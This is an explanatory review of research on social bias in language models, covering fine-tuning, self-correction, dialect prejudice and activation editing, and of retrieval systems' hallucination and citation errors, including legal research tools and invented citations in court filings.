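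Later work suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the words for the association test from the application's own test and found moderate to high correlations for the pronoun task, but still little or none for hate speech. Even embeddings with an association score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun system's accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes the reverse case, in which a strong correlation in a language model vanished when a different dataset was used to measure intrinsic bias.

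An intrinsic test can therefore help if it closely matches the application, but a developer who knows the application that well can usually test it directly.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds because chance alone can change a model's bias scores.

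The study covers 32 cognitive biases, which are mostly errors of reasoning rather than unequal treatment of groups. One is anchoring, where a model asked what share of a budget to allocate may give a higher figure if it is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The list also includes stereotyping and in-group bias, but the main results combine all the biases, so they are only indirect evidence about social bias.

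Each model's scores form a list of 32 numbers, and the researchers measured the distance between these lists.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models built on the same base were about 11% closer to each other in their biases than to models built on the other base. For models with the same fine-tuning data, the figure was about 4%. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

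The comparison supports that ranking, but the groups overlap heavily, and a difference of 11% leaves much of the variation unexplained. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the effect of the base model does not come purely from its pretraining data. Neither instruction dataset was designed to correct a particular bias.

This study supports the Stanford report's warning about inheritance more than the occupation experiment does, but the two results are compatible. Instruction data cover many kinds of question but may contain little about anchoring, whereas a model fine-tuned on 400,000 labelled biographies learns directly which ones belong to surgeons. A base model's bias seems most likely to survive where the fine-tuning data contain little about it, as with the word "gay" in the toxicity task.

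### Repair with 80 examples

If the content of fine-tuning data matters this much, even a small dataset might greatly reduce bias if it covers the right subjects. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tested this at OpenAI in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive subjects, described how a model should respond to each, and prepared 80 questions with sample answers by a professional writer. Seventy questions were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and the other ten addressed weaknesses the researchers had found. In answer to "What makes a person beautiful?", the writer explained that standards differ between people and cultures.

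They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on these examples. To test whether any well-written text would have the same effect, they trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, found that the models trained on the targeted examples followed the desired positions better than both the original and the control models. The benefit grew with model size. On most ordinary tasks, the largest model trained on the targeted examples scored within 1 percentage point of the original.

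Solaiman and Dennison looked for changes in stereotypes by having the models complete phrases such as "She was very" and recording the most characteristic words. The original models' top words for women included "Mom", "Breasts" and a slur. The targeted models produced "Independent" but also "Tomboy". For Muslims, the largest original model's top word was "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism, and the largest targeted model's was "Heterosexual". Smaller targeted models still produced "Terrorism". For Jewish people, the training replaced derogatory words with a new stereotype about intelligence.

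A small number of examples could change the model's answers because it already had most of the language and ideas it needed. For the same reason, the examples probably didn't erase its old associations. All the test questions came from the eight subjects the researchers chose, so the ratings don't show how the models behaved on other subjects. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), which announced the work, described the technique as "still nascent".

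### Asking a model to avoid bias

Two years later, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model trained with human feedback could reduce its own bias when told to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) used models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters and varied RLHF from 50 to 1,000 steps. The training aimed to make the models helpful in conversation.

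On ambiguous BBQ questions, where the correct answer is "unknown", bias was near zero in the smaller models and rose sharply above 22 billion parameters. Adding a request for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes cut the largest model's bias score by about 43%. Having the model first write about how to avoid stereotyping cut it by about 84%. More RLHF also lowered the score, with or without the request.

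According to Ganguli and colleagues, this is because larger models follow instructions better and have learned more about what people mean by bias. They place the threshold at 22 billion parameters, but the title of *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) contradicts this. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are neither morally sensitive nor able to use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves. That conclusion is about how self-correction works, so a model could still give less biased answers without deeper moral understanding.

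A second experiment shows why reducing bias on request differs from removing it. The models had to fill in a pronoun in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that ___ shift would be ending in an hour." For each occupation, the researchers compared the models' probability of filling in a female pronoun with the share of women in that job according to US labour statistics.

Without special instructions, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. When the largest model was told to avoid stereotypes and to reason before answering, the correlation fell to about 0, mostly because it chose "their". When the prompt gave the share of women in each job and asked the model to match it, the correlation rose to nearly 1. The amount of RLHF had no clear effect on these correlations, and InstructGPT's training had not clearly changed its pronoun bias either.

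A user who forgets to ask the model to avoid bias gets its default behaviour. Ganguli and colleagues suggest generating answers with that request in the prompt, then fine-tuning the model on those answers with the request removed. They did not test this, and the improvement might not hold on unfamiliar questions.

### Overcorrection

Training can also replace one bias with its opposite. In a third experiment, Ganguli and colleagues had the models advise a law professor on whether to admit students to a popular class. Each prompt gave a student's race, sex, admission test score and grades. The researchers then changed only the race and measured

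probability of admission if Black − probability of admission if white.

One version of the prompt asked for recommendations "in no way based on the race or gender of the student". With this request and 50 steps of RLHF, the 175-billion-parameter model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students. At about 600 steps, the gap was zero. By 1,000 steps, the model was 10 points more likely to admit them. When the model also reasoned before answering, the gap closed at about 200 steps, and the model then began to favour Black students.

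The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that larger models "can over-correct", especially with more RLHF. They add that favouring Black students may be desirable where a decision is meant to correct historical injustice and local law allows it, and they take no position on which outcome is better. That is a reasonable view of admissions policy, but it does not justify the model's behaviour here, because the professor had asked it to ignore race and it failed to do so at both 50 and 1,000 steps.

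Ganguli and colleagues note that a developer can get close to equality by choosing the right model size and amount of training. But the best stopping point may differ between tests. Bias on BBQ was still falling at 1,000 steps, well after the admissions gap had changed direction. Without the request to ignore race, the largest model never reached equality.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Human raters can mark down an openly racist answer, but they may not notice that a model treats a speaker differently because of dialect. Hofmann and colleagues tested models for this kind of bias by adapting the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics. In the original technique, listeners judge recordings of one person using two languages or dialects, but believe they are hearing different people. Any difference in the ratings must therefore come from how the person speaks.

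The researchers tested language models with pairs of texts that had the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in Standard American English. In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in the first text and "feel too real" in the second. They inserted each text into a prompt about what a person who says this tends to be like, then compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. They also ran the test with texts that differed in meaning, as real speakers' texts do.

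They used the same method to study decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. In hypothetical murder cases, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. These trials are unrealistic, but they isolate the effect of dialect because the prompts contain almost nothing else.

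Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained with human feedback, to see what that training had changed. GPT-3.5 showed much more favourable attitudes to African Americans as a named group, but no clear improvement in its attitudes to African American English. RLHF can leave a prejudice in place in this way, because it does not train the model to avoid prejudiced outputs unless the reward model scores them lower. The two commercial models may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence of cause than a controlled experiment.

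Including African American English in the preference data and penalizing unequal treatment might reduce prejudice against its speakers, but would not necessarily help speakers of other dialects that the raters had not considered.

### Associations and decisions

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) began with GPT-4, which passed standard tests for bias and correctly answered 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions by saying there was not enough information. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other fine-tuned models a word-association test adapted from psychology. For example, a model had to write "boy" or "girl" after each of 14 school subjects.

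The score is the share of "girl" answers assigned to humanities subjects plus the share of "boy" answers assigned to sciences, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one typical response, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to two humanities subjects and five sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In a similar test, GPT-4 assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

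Taken alone, the result for "black" and "white" overstates racial prejudice, because both words have old associations with darkness and light that have nothing to do with people. Bai and colleagues found less bias, but still some, when they used names of African origin instead. Across the eight models, they found a significant association for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

The researchers also tested whether the models made biased decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate and then recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the White candidate as the executive. In another task, a model described a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Nineteen of the 21 decision tests showed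 a significant bias, though the effects were generally weaker than in the association test. The models refused only about 20% of these tasks.

Bai and colleagues report that the association test predicted decisions better than an older measure based on embeddings. But they designed each decision task to match one of the associations, and the experiments on pronouns and hate speech suggest that such matching raises the correlation. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a change in an intrinsic score can leave a model's behaviour unchanged. An association is therefore a reason to test the related decisions, but it cannot replace that test.

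The decision tasks also have the model compare two people directly, and Marcuzzi and colleagues found that such comparisons reveal preferences that do not show up when each person is judged separately. This may help explain why GPT-4 favoured the White candidate here, while many models in résumé studies slightly favour Black-sounding names.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning can also reduce these associations, because a model that writes out its steps may detect that a task involves a stereotype. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai and colleagues' word-association test with and without reasoning, covering 15 stereotypes and repeating each test 50 times.

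| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude (Opus 4.1) | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama (3.3 70B) | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the average score by about 69% in the GPT and Claude families but had no significant effect on Gemini or Llama. The Claude and Gemini comparisons are the cleanest because each used the same model with reasoning on and off. The GPT comparison had to use two different models, and Llama could only be prompted to think step by step. The type of reasoning may therefore explain some of the variation between families.

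Apsel and Jones also tested whether reasoning weakens all learned associations. They used words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears beside words like "damage". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model family, so the reduction seems specific to social stereotypes. The researchers suggest that reasoning brings out values the models learned in post-training. This would fit the results by topic, as reasoning had its largest effect on the well-known stereotype linking Black people with guilt and almost none on words for skin tone, such as "dark" and "light". But companies do not publish enough about their training to confirm this explanation.

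A lower score could also mean that the model recognized the kind of test. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may do better on this task and still show bias in other ways. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' test of benefit decisions, reasoning increased Llama 3.1 70B's preference for women, so developers cannot assume that turning on reasoning will make an application fairer.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

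In their hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. They averaged all results over the four, so the gaps of up to 12% that appeared with realistic company details do not come from one badly worded instruction. Different combinations of detail changed the bias unpredictably, which makes it hard to find a prompt that will work for every employer.

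Removing names would not fully solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. Some résumés named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, and others named Georgetown or Emory. This difference was enough to produce a racial gap. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning, where the stated reasons for decisions sounded neutral.

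The models' preference for Black and female candidates resembles the overcorrection in the law school experiment. However, the hiring experiments did not compare models before and after training on human feedback, so they cannot show that this training caused the preference.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found similar limits to training. Training on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. A December update from the company's interpretability team found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both concern traits other than social bias.

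### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks made it harder for the model to use race and gender, instead of instructing it to ignore them. At each layer, a language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. They ran the model on texts about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

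The edit sets every activation to the same position along that direction. If v is an activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint between the two groups, the edited activation is

v − (v · u − b)u,

where v · u is the activation's position along u. Suppose the groups have average positions of 2 and 4. The midpoint is 3, so an activation at 4.5 moves to 3, and so does one at 1.8. Everything at right angles to this direction stays the same, including, ideally, the candidate's skills and experience.

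Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint caused some models, including Gemma-3, to stop giving valid answers. With the midpoint, scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. In settings where the models initially showed no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

The evidence that the edit generalizes is stronger than it is for most of the training methods. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short machine-written scenarios, then applied them to real résumés and company descriptions. The edit also reduced the gap caused by college names, although they had not used colleges to find the directions. Nguyen and Tan had earlier tried to erase race from two small models, but this cut bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

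An employer can use this method only with access to the model's activations, which companies usually do not provide for closed models. Someone must also name the characteristic in advance and collect examples of each group. Neutralizing race and gender would not necessarily help a candidate whom the model marks down for a disability, an accent or a characteristic nobody has thought to test. Some applications need the information that the edit suppresses. For example, a medical system may have to consider a patient's sex when interpreting a test result.

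## Tests of retrieval

The Stanford report predicted that retrieval systems would have difficulty finding the right passage and basing the answer on it accurately. Researchers have since measured both problems, and some have also measured how retrieved documents affect bias.

### From question to cited answer

Errors can enter, for example, in answering the legal question of when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. Under Planned Parenthood v. Casey, US courts used this standard to judge state restrictions on abortion. The Supreme Court overruled Casey in 2022, in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, so the standard no longer applies.

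*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools on this point of law. The errors in the first four steps below are hypothetical, while those in the last two come from real answers.

1. The system turns the question into a search query. If it copies the phrase "undue burden standard", it will favour documents written while the standard was still law.
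2. It searches for passages that resemble the query. Many systems represent each text as a list of numbers and compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. Many old opinions that apply Casey closely resemble the question, but they no longer state the law.
3. It ranks the passages and keeps the top few, often five. Five old opinions could push Dobbs off the list.
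4. It inserts the passages into the model's input, usually as short excerpts. An excerpt might explain the standard and stop just before the sentence about Dobbs.
5. The model writes an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training. Ask Practical Law AI replied that the standard applies to restrictions before a fetus becomes viable. All three articles it cited discuss the overruling of Casey.
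6. The system attaches citations. Lexis+ AI relied on the overruled standard and linked to Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds. That case is real and still stands, but its description of Casey is out of date.

Small error rates add up over six steps. If each step worked 97% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would work only 83% of the time.

### The same models with and without search

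*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with web search on and off. Each conversation began with a question about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, followed by two more questions. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. For programming, it counted answers that used packages or functions that do not exist.

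| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 30% for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly in two cases, programming for Claude and law for GPT-5.2, but both increases could be due to chance.

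Search was better at preventing wrong references than at making the models report sources accurately. On the research questions, Claude's rate of wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Part of the problem was that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found.

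Under this scoring, a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, and a model without search has to recall exact references as well as facts. The rates without search therefore probably overstate how many claims were false.

On short factual questions, search can remove most errors. OpenAI's o3 answered 49% of SimpleQA correctly without search. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1%, which is near the maximum possible because about 3% of the test's questions are faulty.

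Search also seems to narrow the gap between models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on several kinds of factual task. When the models answered from memory, accuracy ranged from 15.8% for Grok 4 Fast to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they had a search tool, it ranged from 60.0% to 83.8%. The two tasks used different questions, so the figures do not show how much search helped any one model. But *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that when models used web results to find and correct hallucinations, weaker models gained more than stronger ones. Even with search, though, weaker models could still do worse than the best models without it.

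### Incomplete documents

A search often returns documents that are relevant but do not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

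Sufficient documents can still be wrong. An old article explaining the undue burden standard would be sufficient for the abortion question but would lead the model to the wrong answer.

Joren and colleagues found that models declined fewer questions when they had documents. The share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Declining fewer questions is good if the documents contain the answer, but the models also answered many questions when the documents did not. The next table gives results for 115 difficult questions that people sorted by hand.

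| Model | Wrong, sufficient documents | Declined, sufficient documents | Wrong, insufficient documents | Declined, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

When the documents were insufficient to answer a question, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave about four wrong answers for every correct one. The samples are small, and the table does not compare the same questions with and without documents. FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, gives more direct evidence. Without documents, Gemini declined every FreshQA question, so any wrong answer it gave with documents replaced a refusal.

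Retrieval can raise a model's accuracy without much reducing its false answers. When Mistral 7B, a smaller model, was given documents for Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%. Its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%, because most of the gain came from questions it would otherwise have declined to answer.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on 2,000 examples, with "I don't know" as the answer to 400 that had insufficient documents. But refusals on Musique fell from 11.8% with ordinary retrieval to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples all had ordinary answers, which may have taught the model to answer more often.

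Joren and colleagues got better results with a separate check, which combined a second model's judgement of whether the documents were sufficient with the answering model's confidence, and withheld answers that scored poorly. Depending on the model, this raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by at most 2% to 10%. Withholding every answer based on insufficient documents would have discarded many correct ones, because the leading models got 35% to 62% of such questions right on the larger test sets. They could answer some of these without the documents, and for others the documents supplied a missing piece of information.

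### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers have large, well-maintained databases, so their products are a good test of retrieval in a specialist field. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content of Westlaw, its legal database.

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so that they could not select questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Seventy were about law that differs between places or has changed over time, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

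The researchers graded the answers by hand. They marked an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited law that supported it, incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims, and hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

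| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, avoided many errors by not giving a full answer, and it produced almost as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones. When it and Westlaw did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

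Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, then granted access after the researchers published their first results. LexisNexis released a second version of its product after the test. The company said that "our promise is not perfection", but that all its linked citations were free of hallucination. A link to a real case can satisfy that promise even if the answer misrepresents the case, as with Reynolds.

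The questions were deliberately difficult and the tests took place in spring 2024, so these rates do not estimate how often lawyers now get a false answer. They show, however, that the advertising claimed much more than the evidence supported.

### Do the cited sources support the answer?

Citations let readers check an answer, but the cited page may not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. It separately measured whether each link opened, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. As the agents searched more, the factual accuracy of their citations fell consistently, while the other two measures stayed stable. A user who only opened a few links would have missed the decline.

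An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (2025), found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 68% across three AI search engines. For two of them, You.com and Perplexity, 23% to 47% of claims lacked support.

Some links fail to open because the model invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that eight models with search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited, while two deep research agents invented 10.7%. Google's agent cited an average of 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's cited an average of 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two per report. About 10% of OpenAI's links failed to open, but most of those were old addresses that had stopped working.

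Deep research also adds steps where information can change. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a system in which one agent reads web pages and writes a one-page note, which another agent can use to write the report. If the note is wrong, the report can repeat it faithfully and still misrepresent the original web pages.

Citations also show only part of what a system retrieved. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the search results it received and DeepSeek cited 34.1%. A reader cannot tell from the citations whether the uncited pages influenced the answer or contradicted it.

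### Bias from retrieved documents

Retrieved documents can introduce bias even if developers have trained the model to avoid it. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama and two GPT models access to collections in which 0% to 100% of the documents were unfair. For BBQ, the test in which "unknown" is the correct answer to ambiguous questions, an unfair document contained an ambiguous question and the stereotyped answer. A fair document contained a question with enough information to answer it, along with the correct answer.

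Bias generally increased with the share of unfair documents, and 20% was enough to produce biased answers. Removing only the best-known kinds of bias from the collection did not prevent biased answers. GPT-4o became more biased on questions that combined race with another characteristic when the collection contained biased documents about nationality, even though the documents about race were fair.

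Bias rose in several categories, including age and gender, even when every document was fair. The GPT models became less likely to answer "unknown" and more likely to choose a biased answer, much as Joren and colleagues' models declined fewer factual questions when they had documents. The experiment's design may exaggerate the rise in bias. The correct answer to a BBQ question that contains enough information is always one of the people in the story, so the fair documents were all examples of naming someone.

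Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, point out that earlier studies used much shorter documents than real systems retrieve. They instead gave Llama 3 8B five passages of ordinary text from either Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages. The table shows average bias on a combination of three stereotype tests, where a higher score means more bias.

| | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web pages |
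|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, retrieval reduced bias in nine of ten categories, all except socioeconomic status. Parihar and Cheng think that varied text weakens the model's reliance on stereotypes. Reasoning made almost no difference without documents but increased bias with them. Apsel and Jones, in contrast, found that reasoning reduced stereotyped associations in Claude and GPT models. Parihar and Cheng tested a small model and ran each experiment only once, so their result may not apply to those models.

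The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Hu and colleagues filled the collection with documents that closely resembled the test questions, including stereotyped answers, while Parihar and Cheng used general text that seldom addressed the questions directly. A company whose files record biased past decisions is closer to the first case, so retrieval could bring back a bias that fine-tuning had reduced.

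Bias can also enter during the search. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that adding or changing an irrelevant demographic detail in a query caused a fairness failure at the retrieval stage in 28.52% of tests. The model may then treat two people differently only because it received different documents about their cases. A possible remedy, described in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), is to fine-tune the search component to change how much biased content it returns.

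In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025), the search engine and the political leaning of the query both affected the political slant of the news sources returned, but a source's position in the ranking had no measurable effect. Political slant differs from social bias, though slanted sources could affect how an answer portrays a group.

Better ranking may do little to reduce bias. When Hu and colleagues retrieved ten unfair documents and reordered them by relevance before keeping five, the toxicity of the GPT models' output did not change significantly. Having another model summarize the documents first reduced toxicity the most.

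### Would better search fix the errors?

A developer could argue that these faults are specific to particular products and that better search would fix them. Google's and OpenAI's research agents support this argument, since they do similar work but have very different rates of invented links. The legal study allows a more direct test because Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the answers and judged what had contributed to each hallucination. They could attribute a hallucination to more than one cause.

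| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly or misread the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

For Lexis+ AI, the first two causes together contributed to between 47% and 85% of hallucinations, depending on how much they overlapped. If perfect search eliminated all of those, its hallucination rate would fall from 17% to between 3% and 9%. For Westlaw, the two causes contributed to between 23% and 43% of hallucinations, so the rate would fall from 33% to between 19% and 25%. These are rough estimates, because the researchers could not see which excerpts each model had received, but they suggest that better search would have prevented most of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and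 less than half of Westlaw's.

Some of Westlaw's mistakes were simple misreadings. For example, it stated that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the company a player was suing.

Models also make errors when they are given the documents they need. In Joren and colleagues' test, models gave wrong answers to between 3.2% and 25.4% of questions when the documents were sufficient to answer them. Cheng and colleagues gave models a document and checked whether long answers stayed faithful to it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74.2% of the time. Better search could not have raised that score, because the model already had the document.

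Search also depends on the accuracy of the sources it finds. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a detection tool to estimate that AI had generated about 16% of the distinct sources cited by four AI search engines. These sources are not necessarily false, but if one contains a hallucination, another model can quote and cite it accurately.

More capable models do not necessarily read documents better. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Cheng and colleagues' search questions, but 5 points lower on faithfulness to a supplied document.

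## Errors and bias in systems in use

The evidence about systems in use comes mainly from courts, journalists and the developers themselves, who count very different things. Most wrong answers in ordinary use leave no public record. Users also ask whatever they like, whereas researchers choose the questions in laboratory tests, often because they are hard for models.

### Invented citations in court

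The first widely publicized case was Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's lawsuit in New York against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them $5,000. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls naively assuming that the story would spread and "inoculate" many lawyers against similar mistakes.

The number of known court cases involving AI-generated fake legal content has grown quickly. Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of them. It held 129 cases from 12 countries around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,600 from 35 countries by June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). When Vaquill, an AI vendor, checked the database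 in October 2026, it found 2,184 cases, about 17 times as many as in May 2025. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It excludes allegations, with some exceptions. It also misses invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer caught before filing. The database relies partly on people sending in cases, so countries where more people do so will have higher totals.

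The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If lawyers used chatbots three times as much and the chatbots invented citations half as often, the number of filings with invented citations would still rise by 50%. Judges may also have become more suspicious and started checking more citations. The growth does show that the problem has persisted through several generations of models and a great deal of publicity.

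In a January ruling quoted in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote that invented court opinions waste the other side's time and money, and may harm the reputation of the judges falsely named as their authors. Some courts now have written rules that require checking citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to one US state's court rules under which filers must verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

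Legal citations are unusually easy to check. Anyone with a legal database can look up a case, and the opposing side has a strong reason to do so. Someone who gets an invented fact about a medicine or a tax rule has no opponent looking for the mistake. Hallucinations may therefore be best documented in law even if they are more common in other fields.

### Answers about the news

Journalists have counted errors more systematically. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, drew on journalists from 22 media organizations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs.

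| Problem found | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, however small | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious problem with sources | 31% |
| Major factual error | 20% |

The 45% figure that news coverage mostly repeated is not a hallucination rate, because an answer could have a significant issue without containing a false statement. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, the journalists also graded whether answers gave enough context and separated fact from opinion. The 20% of answers with major factual errors is the closest figure to a hallucination rate, though some of the sourcing problems also qualify as hallucinations, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it.

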